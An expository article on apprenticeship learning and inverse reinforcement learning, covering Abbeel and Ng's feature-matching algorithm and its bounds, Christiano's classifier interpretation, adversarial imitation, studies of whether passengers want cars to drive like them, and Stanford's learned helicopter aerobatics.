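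The guaranteed progress per round can be tiny. With 15 features and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the factor is about 0.9997, and the proof allows for about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds in their driving simulator, which also had 15 features.

The second theorem deals with the fact that the learner has only recordings, from which it must estimate μ_E. It says that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loop then ends within the number of rounds above and gives a policy whose value is at most ε below the expert's. This holds for any true reward with allowed weights, and the expert need not be optimal.

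This example uses the same 15 features and δ = 0.05, a 5% risk of failure. It also sets ε(1−γ) = 0.1, which allows a shortfall of a tenth of the largest total that any policy could earn, because rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 1/(1−γ). The first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000, and the natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so the theorem's formula gives about 19,200 demonstrations. Halving the shortfall would quadruple that number, while cutting the risk of failure to 0.5% would raise it only to about 26,100.

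The figure of 19,200 drives is a worst-case bound, and nobody would need to record that many in practice. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds however much the expert's feature totals vary from trip to trip, and the proof allows for all 15 estimates being off in the worst direction at the same time. If the expert drives much the same way each time, far fewer recordings give a good estimate. Syed and Schapire proved a tighter bound for their own algorithm, and believed that the same analysis applied to the projection version. If every other calculation is exact, their formula gives about 11,500 drives for the numbers above. The difference grows with the number of features. For 1,000 features, the 2004 bound is about 2.1 million drives and theirs is about 19,000.

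The number of states does not appear in either theorem, so a learner that has to estimate 64 totals faces the same statistical problem on a grid of 16,384 squares as on one of a million. Abbeel and Ng compared the 2004 method with three simpler ones on their grid. One repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block of squares. The 2004 method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The method that repeated the expert's actions needed far more, and the block rules never reached that level because they were too crude to express the expert's policy.

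The comparison is somewhat generous to the 2004 method. It had an exact model of how moves on the grid turn out, which the simpler methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by whichever policy in its collection did best under the true reward, so the result assumes a designer who always picks the best policy.

### Reward or classifier?

The 2004 learner therefore adopts the expert's reward only in a loose sense. It optimises one reward after another, dropping each when the next round begins, and its final mixture doesn't maximise any of them. On the three-lane road, the mixture earns only what the expert earns, and under each reward P or Q alone would earn more. A learner that had adopted the second reward would never leave the middle lane. A designer who picks Q by inspection does get a policy that maximises one of the inferred rewards, but the designer has checked only Q's driving,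 not whether that reward matches the expert's.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano suggests calling these rewards classifiers. He starts from Abbeel and Ng's remark that a support vector machine can carry out step 2. This standard tool separates two groups of points by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Here one group contains the expert's feature expectations, the other contains those of the learner's policies, and the weights describe the direction that best separates them. On Christiano's reading, the inferred reward is a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, and in each round reinforcement learning looks for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert's. He finds both "reward" and "classifier" reasonable, since the classifier should end up close to some criterion for successful, human-like performance, but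 he prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

Christiano's reading also explains why step 2 compares the expert with every earlier policy. He points out that a classifier trained only against the learner's latest policy could cycle. On the three-lane road, if the expert were compared only with P, the best weights would reward the middle lane and penalise the right one, so the learner would switch to Q. If the expert were then compared only with Q, the best weights would do the opposite, and the learner would return to P. It would alternate between the two forever, and neither matches the expert. Christiano describes this as a zero-sum game between classifier and learner, in which it is a bad idea to respond only to the opponent's last move.

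He concludes that the method "directly imitates" the expert, although it uses reinforcement learning, and that it will reproduce every quirk that shows up in a linear combination of the features. The learner can't tell which features have a weight of zero in the expert's reward, so it has to match them all. If position on the road is a feature and the expert drifts towards the hard shoulder when she is tired, the learner will drift just as much. By the same reasoning, it will do about as well as she does but no better, a limit that Syed and Schapire set out to remove.

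In a companion post, *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano separates two aims that are often both called "learning the expert's reward". A "liberal" learner tries to work out the expert's actual goals and pursues them, possibly by means the expert would never use. It needs assumptions about which goals are likely and about the expert's limitations. A "conservative" learner tries to do at least as well as the expert by every preference in some large class, so in practice it has to imitate the expert closely. The 2004 algorithm is conservative, and its class of preferences is the weighted sums of the features. The 2004 paper's introduction, which describes the reward as the most transferable definition of a task, reads more like a case for the liberal kind.

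### Matching the expert's visits

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) looked beyond Abbeel and Ng's loop. They found that, in general, even a learner that infers a reward by IRL and then runs reinforcement learning on it ends up matching the expert's pattern of visits.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

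which is the discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The value of any policy under any reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) times the reward for that state and action. Feature expectations condense this table into a few totals, and much gets lost on the way. The full table separates "in the right lane, lorry ahead, steer left" from "in the right lane, lorry ahead, carry on", so a driver who overtakes lorries no longer looks the same as one who never changes lanes. In fact, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy.

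Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and with a version of IRL that favours policies with high entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues' does. Let ψ be a penalty that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and ψ* is a function derived from ψ that measures how far apart the two patterns are. With no penalty at all, the learner's pattern of visits equals the expert's exactly. If the penalty rules out everything except weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, then ψ* becomes the distance between the two lists of feature expectations. That is the quantity which the 2004 algorithm drives towards zero, so the older method is a special case, apart from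 the entropy term.

The proof also makes precise the idea that the reward is a tool. Ho and Ermon show that IRL is the dual of a matching problem, which is to find the highest-entropy policy that visits each state and action as often as the expert does. A standard way to solve a problem with such constraints is to set a penalty for breaking each one and adjust the penalties until the policy meets them all. The costs that IRL infers are these penalties. If the learner spends more time in the left lane than the expert does, the cost of the left lane goes up. Unlike the intermediate weights in Abbeel and Ng's loop, the final costs do explain the expert's behaviour, but their role in the calculation is to make the learner match the expert's pattern of visits.

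If matching is the result anyway, a learner might as well aim at it directly. Exact matching doesn't work with a limited set of recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore trained a neural network to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and used its output as the cost function. They alternated between improving this classifier and improving the policy. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by fooling another. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano also compared the classifier in his own proposal to the one in these networks. Elsewhere he wrote that he would like neural networks to replace the support vector machine.

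Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on known cost functions so that they could score the imitators. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. Matching feature expectations worked well on the simplest tasks, but on a four-legged robot called Ant it did worse than acting at random. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to the choice of features. If no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour well, matching them doesn't reproduce it. The new method is more flexible, but it needed about as many trial runs as training the experts on the true cost functions did.

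Once training has succeeded, an observer can learn very little about the task from the classifier. If the learner's visits match the expert's exactly, the best any classifier can do is answer "50%" everywhere, which gives good driving and crashing the same score. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, doesn't fully count the method as inverse reinforcement learning because it doesn't recover the reward function. *TAD* (2026), which uses such a score to train one robot controller to imitate another, explicitly describes its reward as a measure of similarity to the teacher, not of success at the task.

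Richer classifiers also leave part of the 2004 problem unsolved, because somebody still decides what they can detect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies the idea to written answers. Its classifier compares them on eight measurements, including length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the program's answers differ from the human's in a way that changes none of the eight, the reward stays the same, just as the learner on the three-lane road isn't penalised for hitting the lorries.

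## What did the simulated driver copy, and would a passenger want it?

Abbeel and Ng tested the 2004 algorithm on a grid with a known reward, where they could measure how well the learner did, and on a simulated highway with no known reward, where they could only watch it drive. On the highway, the learner copied deliberate ramming as readily as careful driving. Abbeel and Ng gave the demonstrations themselves and judged the copies by eye, without having anyone experience the driving as a passenger. Later researchers did put people in the passenger's position, and many of those people preferred a driving style different from their own.

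### Counting demonstrations on a grid

On the 128-by-128 grid, where three moves in ten fail and send the learner in a random direction, the 2004 method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The three simpler methods either needed far more demonstrations or never came as close. Abbeel and Ng plotted the results on a scale from one demonstration to 100,000.

The method that repeats the expert's actions learns slowly because even a demonstration of 300 steps passes through less than 2% of the squares, so the learner has to guess most of the time. With very few demonstrations, the two methods that learn one rule per block do better, because a single observation applies to all 256 squares of a block.

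Abbeel and Ng also ran a version in which they told the learner which blocks carried a reward, but not how large the reward was. This learner needed even fewer demonstrations, so a designer who knows which features matter can save the expert some work.

### Five ways to drive down a highway

The highway simulator is much cruder than a real road. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other cars. The driver has five actions: steer into the left, middle or right lane, or drive off the road on the left or right. Since the driver can't brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the fifteen features record where the car is, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision.

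One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so the learner received a single recording of 1,200 samples per style. The theorem on sample size would require thousands of separate drives. Abbeel and Ng then ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. Their collision results were as follows:

| Style | What the demonstrator did | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions |
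|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | Kept to the right lane, but left the road to avoid cars in it | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | Drove off the road on the right, but came back to hit cars in the right lane | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
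| Middle lane | Stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The collision figures are shares of driving time. The "nasty" demonstrator's figure of 0.1167 is 140 samples out of 1,200, which means the demonstrator spent 14 seconds of the two minutes hitting other cars. The learner's figure comes to about 16 seconds. If the demonstrator cared only about collisions, the learner did better than the demonstrator, and the 2004 definition counts that as success.

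The algorithm cannot reject a bad demonstration. It receives fifteen totals from the expert, one of which is for collisions, and it learns a negative weight on collisions if the demonstrator avoids cars or a positive weight if the demonstrator rams them. The guarantee applies in both cases because it holds for any allowed weights. To avoid getting a car that rams others, somebody has to choose a different demonstrator or reject the policy afterwards.

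The learned weights can distinguish a driver who seeks out crashes from one who is indifferent to them, even when their collision totals are the same. The "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" demonstrators each spent 72 samples in collisions, but the first was aiming at the other cars and the second was ignoring them. For the "right lane nasty" driver, the weight on collisions is nearly twice the weight on the right lane (0.0590). For the "middle lane" driver, it is about a ninetieth of the weight on the middle lane (0.8126).

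Some weights are harder to interpret. The "right lane nasty" demonstrator spent 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane received a slightly larger weight (0.0590) than driving off the road (0.0564). The nine other distance features, whose weights Abbeel and Ng did not print, may account for this. Their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and they claim only that the weights "generally make intuitive sense".

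The "nice" learner's collision rate of 0.0001 means one sample in 10,000, or roughly a tenth of a second of collision every 17 minutes. That would be a disaster on a real road, but it adds very little to the distance that the algorithm tries to reduce. The learner also spent 9% of its time in the left lane, compared with the demonstrator's 13%, and that harmless difference adds far more. Two minutes of driving without an accident also can't show whether a driver never crashes or crashes once an hour.

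Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm was "qualitatively able to mimic" the demonstrated style every time. They could not give a score because, unlike on the grid, nobody had written down a true reward for any of the five styles. Their verdict is plausible because most of the totals are close, but they knew what each style should look like and had selected the policies on that basis.

The researcher who rammed cars for two minutes presumably doesn't want to travel that way, but the learning algorithm couldn't distinguish a performance from a real preference. Most drivers aren't performing, so their driving should be a better guide to what they want. But it only shows what they want while driving, and they may want something different as passengers in a self-driving car.

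### Would people choose their own driving?

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) count the 2004 paper among the works based on the assumption that a car should learn its user's style. This is slightly unfair, since the 2004 learner replaces the driver and has no passenger. But anyone who sold a car built on that method would be making that assumption.

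Basu and colleagues first had 15 students each drive a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slows down. In a later session, the students sat as passengers while the simulated car carried out some of these tasks in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because people in a pilot study had recognised their own struggles with the brake.

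Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average the preferred style was more defensive, as measured by features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions (p = 0.012). The evidence is probably weaker than that p-value suggests, because the test uses about 60 choices made by only 15 people. The effect varied with the task. In the task where the car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than even the "defensive" car, and the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

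On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify the one that really was. One student complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although it was replaying the student's own driving. So if a manufacturer asked customers whether they wanted a car that drove as they do, many would say yes, but a car that learned from their demonstrations might disappoint them.

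The students sat at a table with a steering wheel, in front of a projection screen, and felt no motion. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a real car cabin on a moving platform. They recruited 42 people in Germany, of whom 32 finished and ten dropped out with motion sickness. The participants steered along five kilometres of winding country road, supposedly to get to know the route, while the simulator secretly recorded them. They then rode the same road in four styles, in clear weather and in rain:

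- "passive", which cut corners little, accelerated gently and moved up to 22 centimetres aside for oncoming lorries
- "rail", which aimed for the centre of the lane
- "sportive", which cut corners and took bends harder
- a replay of the participant's own drive

Their average ratings, with higher numbers better, were:

| Style | Comfort (of 10) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Trust in the system (of 5) | Developers take my well-being seriously (of 5) |
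|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 | 4.16 |
| Rail | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Own drive, replayed | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 | 3.61 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 | 3.34 |

Participants rated a replay of their own driving below the passive style on all four measures. They even thought the car's developers cared less about their well-being when it drove exactly as they had (last column). Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no similarity.

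The comparison favours the passive style in two ways. The replay reproduced every wobble of a person steering an unfamiliar simulator, while the other styles came from smooth controllers. Participants also controlled only the steering, because a program set the speed even during the manual drive. Part of the passive style's lead may have come from slowing down more in the bends, which participants could not do.

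Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, avoided the problem of a fixed menu by letting people set the driving style themselves. Fourteen participants drove manually on a simulated highway, then rode in an automated car and adjusted its driving on a screen, for example by changing how close it got to the car in front before it began to overtake. Compared with their own driving, the rides they set up were slower and smoother, closer to the lane centre, and further from the car in front.

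Some of that difference comes from the software. The screen had no control for how closely the car kept to the lane centre, so the participants can't have chosen the better centring. Shah and colleagues also report that people's automated styles were often the inverse of their manual ones, using a measure of whether two lists of driving features point in the same direction. If the calculation compared both drives with a common average, a general shift towards caution would produce the same result, so the finding need not mean that the fastest drivers wanted the slowest cars.

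### The evidence on the other side

Other studies have found that people do like their own style. In *Should my car drive as I do?*, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) studied overtaking on a two-lane highway in two simulator experiments. They recorded people's manual driving, grouped it into four typical styles for each traffic situation, and invited the drivers back to ride in an automated car. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, though some preferred a different one. All the drivers disliked styles that combined small safety margins with high acceleration.

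*Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017), a set of slides, gives more details of what appears to be the same research. Forty-one people overtook 25 times in each of three situations, and 35 of them returned months later as passengers. They experienced three overtaking manoeuvres at a time and named the best and the worst. This is the research most favourable to copying, and a majority did favour a style like their own. But the drivers whose style would most worry a passenger, those with short gaps and high sideways acceleration, wanted larger gaps and gentler steering when the car drove.

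Age also affects which driving style passengers prefer. *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving* (Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 2018) compared 20 younger and 20 older drivers, who each completed one manual and four automated drives in a simulator. They used a handset to signal discomfort during each ride and rated the ride afterwards. The younger group preferred familiar styles, based on their own driving, while the older group preferred styles that tended to be faster than their own.

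The project's final report, *Abschlussbericht „DriveMe“* by Hartwich, Pech and colleagues, gives the age ranges as 25 to 45 and 65 to 85. In a follow-up, the 20 younger drivers rode in a real car on a test track. They gave their best ratings to their own style or a fast one, and rejected a slow one. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that passengers want to be driven more slowly than they drive themselves, and a car more cautious than its owner would have annoyed both groups.

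Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, found that automated rides felt more comfortable and more natural when they were closer to the participant's own driving in speed, lane position and some other respects. Participants drove a simulated British route and also rode it in three automated styles: defensive, aggressive, and one that drove more like a machine than a person. Haselberger and colleagues list what seems to be the same experiment as having 24 participants. For each of 24 stretches of road, Peng and colleagues calculated how much the automated car's driving differed from the participant's own.

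However, none of the three styles was the participant's own, so the study doesn't show that a perfect copy would have done best. Someone might prefer a car that drives roughly as they do but a little more gently. The similarity score also can't fully distinguish driving like the participant from driving like a human. If the machine-like style was uncomfortable and unlike everyone's driving, similarity and comfort would rise together even if nobody cared whether the car shared their habits. In a thesis that draws on the same research, Peng adds that copying people's sideways jerk might make the ratings worse.

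These studies conflict partly because they offered people different alternatives to their own driving style. That style compares well with a slow car on a test track but badly with a smooth controller on a road full of bends and lorries. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between people's own style and their preferred one depended significantly on the task, so one person may want the car to copy them in some manoeuvres but not others. The samples are also small (14 to 42 people each), and nearly all the rides were in simulators, where a short gap between vehicles can't hurt anyone.

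### What changes in the passenger seat

A driver who becomes a passenger still wants to arrive on time and unharmed, but the same movements of the car can affect her differently. She no longer knows the car is about to brake until it slows down. When it follows another car closely, she can't rely on her own readiness to react. Basu and colleagues connect their result to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Haselberger and colleagues cite a study in which people found the same kind of motion more demanding in an automated car than when they were driving.

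A small example shows how this can reverse a choice. Suppose a driver can stay one or two seconds behind the car ahead. She loses 2 points with the longer gap, because other cars cut in and she arrives later. When she is driving, she also loses 1 point to unease at one second and none at two. The totals are −1 for one second and −2 for two, so she follows closely. When a program drives, she loses 4 points to unease at one second and 1 point at two. The totals become −4 and −3, so she wants the longer gap. She dislikes being late as much as before, but a learner that copied her driving would still follow one second behind.

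The 2004 model can't represent this difference, because its reward doesn't depend on who is driving. Haselberger and colleagues' replay repeated the car movements that the participant had produced. If participants had steered as well as they could by such a reward, they shouldn't have preferred any other style they could have used. Their lower ratings of the replay could mean that they had steered badly by their own standards, that the passive style did things they couldn't do, or that what they wanted depended on who was driving. The study can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

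Hartwich and colleagues describe the older drivers in their study as driving slowly because age had affected their driving, which is probably at least part of the reason. The automated car did not share that limitation, so these drivers could enjoy a faster ride without having to control the car at that speed. An apprentice that inferred a preference for low speed from their driving would have mistaken a limit on their ability for a goal, much as the video-game player's special skill misled the learner in Christiano's example.

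Automation made both age groups more comfortable, but it reduced the younger drivers' enjoyment. They evidently valued the driving itself, and no style the car adopts will fully replace that. A young man who corners hard for fun may find it merely unpleasant as a passenger in a car that copies him.

Still, a person's driving does contain information about the ride they want. Käthner and Griesche tried to predict each person's preferred automated style from how they drove manually, without assuming the two were the same. They scored a style by how often people named it best minus how often they named it worst, divided by the number of ratings, so the highest possible score is 1. When the left lane was empty, the style predicted for each person scored 0.48 on average, against 0.41 for the most popular style overall. With a car approaching at 160 km/h in the left lane, the scores were 0.48 and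 0.23. The slides include no test on drivers whose ratings weren't used to build the prediction, so the advantage may be smaller for a new customer.

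## How did helicopters learn from a pilot?

A radio-controlled helicopter has no passengers, so nobody has to like the ride. Between 2003 and 2010, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford taught such helicopters to fly themselves with the help of human pilots, who flew them from the ground. This work became a standard example of apprenticeship learning, but at first the reward didn't come from the pilot. The researchers wrote it, and used the pilot's flights only to model how the helicopter responds to its controls. The pilot's contribution grew over the years:

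| Years | Manoeuvres | What the pilot's flights supplied | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Hovering, competition manoeuvres, hovering upside down | Data for a model of the helicopter | The target path and the whole reward |
| 2006 | Flips, rolls and funnels | Data for the model, and a standard to adjust the reward against | The target path and the final weights in the reward |
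| 2008–2010 | Airshows, tic-tocs, emergency landings, chaos | Data for the model, and most of the target path | Corrections to the path, and the penalties for leaving it |

### A hand-written reward

*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes a controller for a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter 3.6 metres long. Fifty times a second, the controller set four controls: two that tilt the main rotor, one for its thrust, and one for the tail rotor. To model how these controls affect the helicopter's flight, the team recorded a human pilot flying it. They fitted the model to 339 seconds of flight and tested its predictions on another 140 seconds.

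The reward for hovering owed almost nothing to these recordings. It was

R(s) = −[ α₁(x − x\*)² + α₂(y − y\*)² + α₃(z − z\*)² + α₄ẋ² + α₅ẏ² + α₆ż² + α₇(ω − ω\*)² ]

Here x, y and z give the helicopter's position and ω its heading, a star marks the desired value, and a dot marks a speed. The helicopter loses reward for being in the wrong place, for moving, and for pointing the wrong way. A further penalty on the squares of the four control settings encourages gentle flying. Ng and colleagues set the weights α by a rule of thumb, to make all the terms roughly the same size, rather than by inferring what the pilot cared about.

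The recordings affected the reward in one indirect way. The model's calculation broke down when the recordings contained too little that resembled the current situation. The simulator treated this as a crash and subtracted 50,000 points, which kept the learner to conditions the pilot had already flown in.

On its first flight, the learned controller hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. The team then chose three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition, including one that involves flying backwards around a triangle. To move the helicopter, the program slides the desired position along the route, and the helicopter always lags a little behind. The hovering reward would have worked badly here because it would have penalised this lag even when the helicopter was exactly on the route, encouraging the controller to fly more aggressively to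 catch up.

Ng and colleagues therefore measured the helicopter's distance from the part of the route it was flying. They also added a bonus for progress, since a helicopter that stopped on the route would otherwise not be penalized for its position. They chose both changes by reasoning about the task, not by inferring anything from the pilot.

In 2004, Ng and a different group of colleagues got a helicopter to hover upside down. They again wrote a reward of this form by hand and used a pilot's flights to build the model.

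### Adjusting the weights to match the pilot

Two years later, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues tried the 2004 apprenticeship algorithm on a real helicopter (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*). They wanted the helicopter to do forward flips, sideways rolls and two kinds of "funnel", in which it flies sideways in a circle, leaning steeply, with either its tail or its nose towards the centre.

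The team used the pilot's flights for both the model and the reward. For the flips and rolls, they fitted the model to five minutes of flying in which the pilot moved each control back and forth at varying speeds. The pilot stayed upright throughout because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model could still predict inverted flight because, gravity aside, the forces on a helicopter relative to its own body don't depend on which way up it is. If a controller flew badly, the team added its flight to the data and fitted the model again, which never took more than three rounds. They never had to let a learning program experiment freely with a real helicopter, which would have crashed it.

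The reward had 24 features, which measured how far the helicopter was from its target state, how large the control inputs were, how much the inputs changed from one moment to the next, and how errors built up over time. The team recorded the pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights for these features, but the intermediate weights were "often unsafe to fly".

Abbeel and colleagues don't explain why, but the algorithm's loop may be the reason. As on the three-lane road, an intermediate reward can leave out something that matters to the expert. That does no harm in a driving simulator, but a real helicopter may hit the ground if an intermediate reward leaves out altitude.

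The team kept the general idea of the algorithm but changed the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot, raised or lowered the weights on those features, and tried again. For the flip, the process went as follows:

1. They wrote down a target path for the ideal flip, a full forward rotation on the spot.
2. They spent about an hour choosing weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator.
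3. They flew it on the real helicopter, where it oscillated. The pilot's flips did not.
4. They raised the penalty for changing the controls from one moment to the next, which gave them the final controller. They used the same weights for the roll.

In this example, the comparison with the pilot changed a single penalty, and the researchers had chosen everything else. The paper's conclusion overstates the algorithms' role when it says that apprenticeship learning algorithms determined the reward. The 2004 guarantee also doesn't apply to weights adjusted this way, because its proof assumes that the learner computes new weights by a fixed rule in every round.

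The helicopter flew the tail-in funnel very accurately. Over twelve circuits, it was typically 1.5 metres from the target path, an accuracy that expert pilots can maintain for one or two circuits at most. The flips and rolls were reliable, but Abbeel, Coates and Ng later rated them as novice-level in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010).

Much of the difficulty came from the hand-written target paths. A path that looks right on paper may be impossible for a helicopter to fly, so the controller has to trade one error against another. The team also tried and repeatedly failed to write a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings quickly back and forth with its tail pointing down, like an upside-down pendulum.

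### The path the pilot meant to fly

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, derived the target path from the pilot's demonstrations instead. Even an expert pilot rarely gives a perfect demonstration, and during repeated flips the helicopter tends to drift from where it started. But a pilot makes different mistakes each time, so several demonstrations together may show what the pilot was trying to do. The team typically recorded about ten and kept the best five or so.

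Averaging the demonstrations doesn't work, because the pilot never flies at exactly the same pace twice. Suppose that, four seconds in, the helicopter is upright in one recording and upside down in another. To stay up in these two positions, it needs its rotor to push in opposite directions relative to its body. The two average to zero thrust, so a helicopter that followed the average would fall.

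Coates and colleagues assumed instead that there is one hidden path, the one the pilot intended, and that every recording is an imperfect observation of it. If zₜ is the intended state and control setting at step t, their model has two main parts:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + βₜ + noise

yⱼ = z\_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise

The first equation requires the intended path to be one the helicopter can fly. The function f is the rough model of the helicopter's dynamics, and βₜ corrects the model's errors at step t of the manoeuvre. In the second equation, yⱼ is the j-th sample of a recording, and τ(j) is the matching step on the intended path. The term δⱼ is the helicopter's slowly changing drift, and the noise covers sensor errors and the pilot's momentary slips.

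The intended path has twice as many steps as an average recording. Each sample in a recording is one, two or three steps further along the path than the sample before it. Two steps is the normal pace, one means the pilot is flying the manoeuvre slowly, and three means he is flying it fast.

The difficulty is that the alignment and the path depend on each other. Nobody can align the recordings without knowing the path, or estimate the path without aligning the recordings. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

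1. Start by spreading each recording evenly along the path.
2. With that alignment fixed, estimate the most likely path. A Kalman smoother does this, a standard tool that combines noisy measurements with a model of how things move.
3. Update the estimates of how large the various errors are.
4. With the path fixed, find the best alignment for each recording.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers stop changing.

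Step 4 uses dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, where it matches recordings of people speaking at different speeds. Let Q(j, t) be the best score for the recording up to sample j, if that sample belongs at step t. Then

Q(j, t) = ℓ(yⱼ | zₜ) + max over t′ of [ ℓ(t | t′) + Q(j−1, t′) ]

where t′ is one, two or three steps before t. The first term measures how well the sample fits the path at step t, and ℓ(t | t′) measures how likely a jump of that length is. Because each score builds on the previous ones, the program doesn't have to try every possible alignment separately.

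The pilot could also help by giving advice. He knew that a good flip stays in one place, although his own flips drifted, and the team entered this as one more uncertain observation of the path. Suppose the recordings put the helicopter 3 metres east of its starting point with a variance of 4, and the advice puts it at 0 with a variance of 1. Ignoring everything else in the model, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

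(3/4 + 0/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.6 metres

The advice can't pull the estimate all the way to zero, which is right, because no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot. The advice also helps when the pilot makes the same mistake in every demonstration. Because the mistake appears in every recording, the algorithm would otherwise treat it as part of what he intended.

### Was the reward learned?

Once they had a target path, Abbeel and colleagues still had to choose a reward. Theirs penalised the helicopter for leaving the path, for using different control settings from those on the path, and for changing the settings at a different rate. In 2006 the weights had needed careful tuning, but this time a fairly wide range of rewards worked. They thought this was probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred path. If it can keep every error small at once, the reward's trade-offs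 between errors matter much less.

*The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary published in 2009, describes this as learning the reward function from the pilot. In helicopter aerobatics, the reward specifies which paths are desirable and how to penalise deviations from them. The pilot's demonstrations supplied the path, but the researchers still chose the penalties. Coates and colleagues distinguished their method from inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". Their description is more accurate, though the path provided most of what a learned reward would have.

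The same commentary explains why they didn't clone the pilot's actions. Earlier researchers had tried this with a small plane, using decision trees, and had trouble whenever a disturbance put the plane in an unfamiliar state, a common problem with cloning. A controller with a target path and a model of the helicopter's dynamics can compute how to return to the path. The Stanford controller did this twenty times a second during flight, planning two seconds ahead each time. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off its path that it had to turn 90 degrees inward to return.

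### Flight results

The helicopter flew a tic-toc on the first attempt with the inferred path. During rolls, its position varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the 2006 controller, and it used less thrust. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the inferred path, because the new controller also had a better model of the helicopter. The old model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity. After aligning the recordings, the team found that these errors occurred at the same points in the manoeuvre each time, so they could correct the model separately for each moment.

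They also had the helicopter fly whole airshows, with manoeuvres such as loops, stall-turns and flips in rapid succession. On the first run of one airshow, it was typically 3.29 metres from the target path. The team then added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model, without new demonstrations, and reduced this distance to 1.75 metres, a little more than the helicopter's length.

Abbeel and colleagues report that their controllers fly as well as their expert pilot and often better. The helicopter followed the target path more consistently than he did, but this test is somewhat circular because their own algorithm produced that path. The loops the algorithm inferred were also rounder than the ones he flew, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. The pilot agreed that the controller had flown better than he had in his demonstrations.

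### Chaos from flips

The helicopter learned a manoeuvre called chaos from demonstrations of ordinary in-place flips, without a demonstration of chaos itself. In chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning around its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. Many pilots consider it the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre.

The team did this by handling the spin separately. They removed it from the target path, the model and the reward, so the controller only had to get the tilt of the rotor right and could ignore where the nose pointed. A spin rate of zero gives an ordinary flip. The researchers set it to 320 degrees per second, which produced the maneuver known as "chaos".

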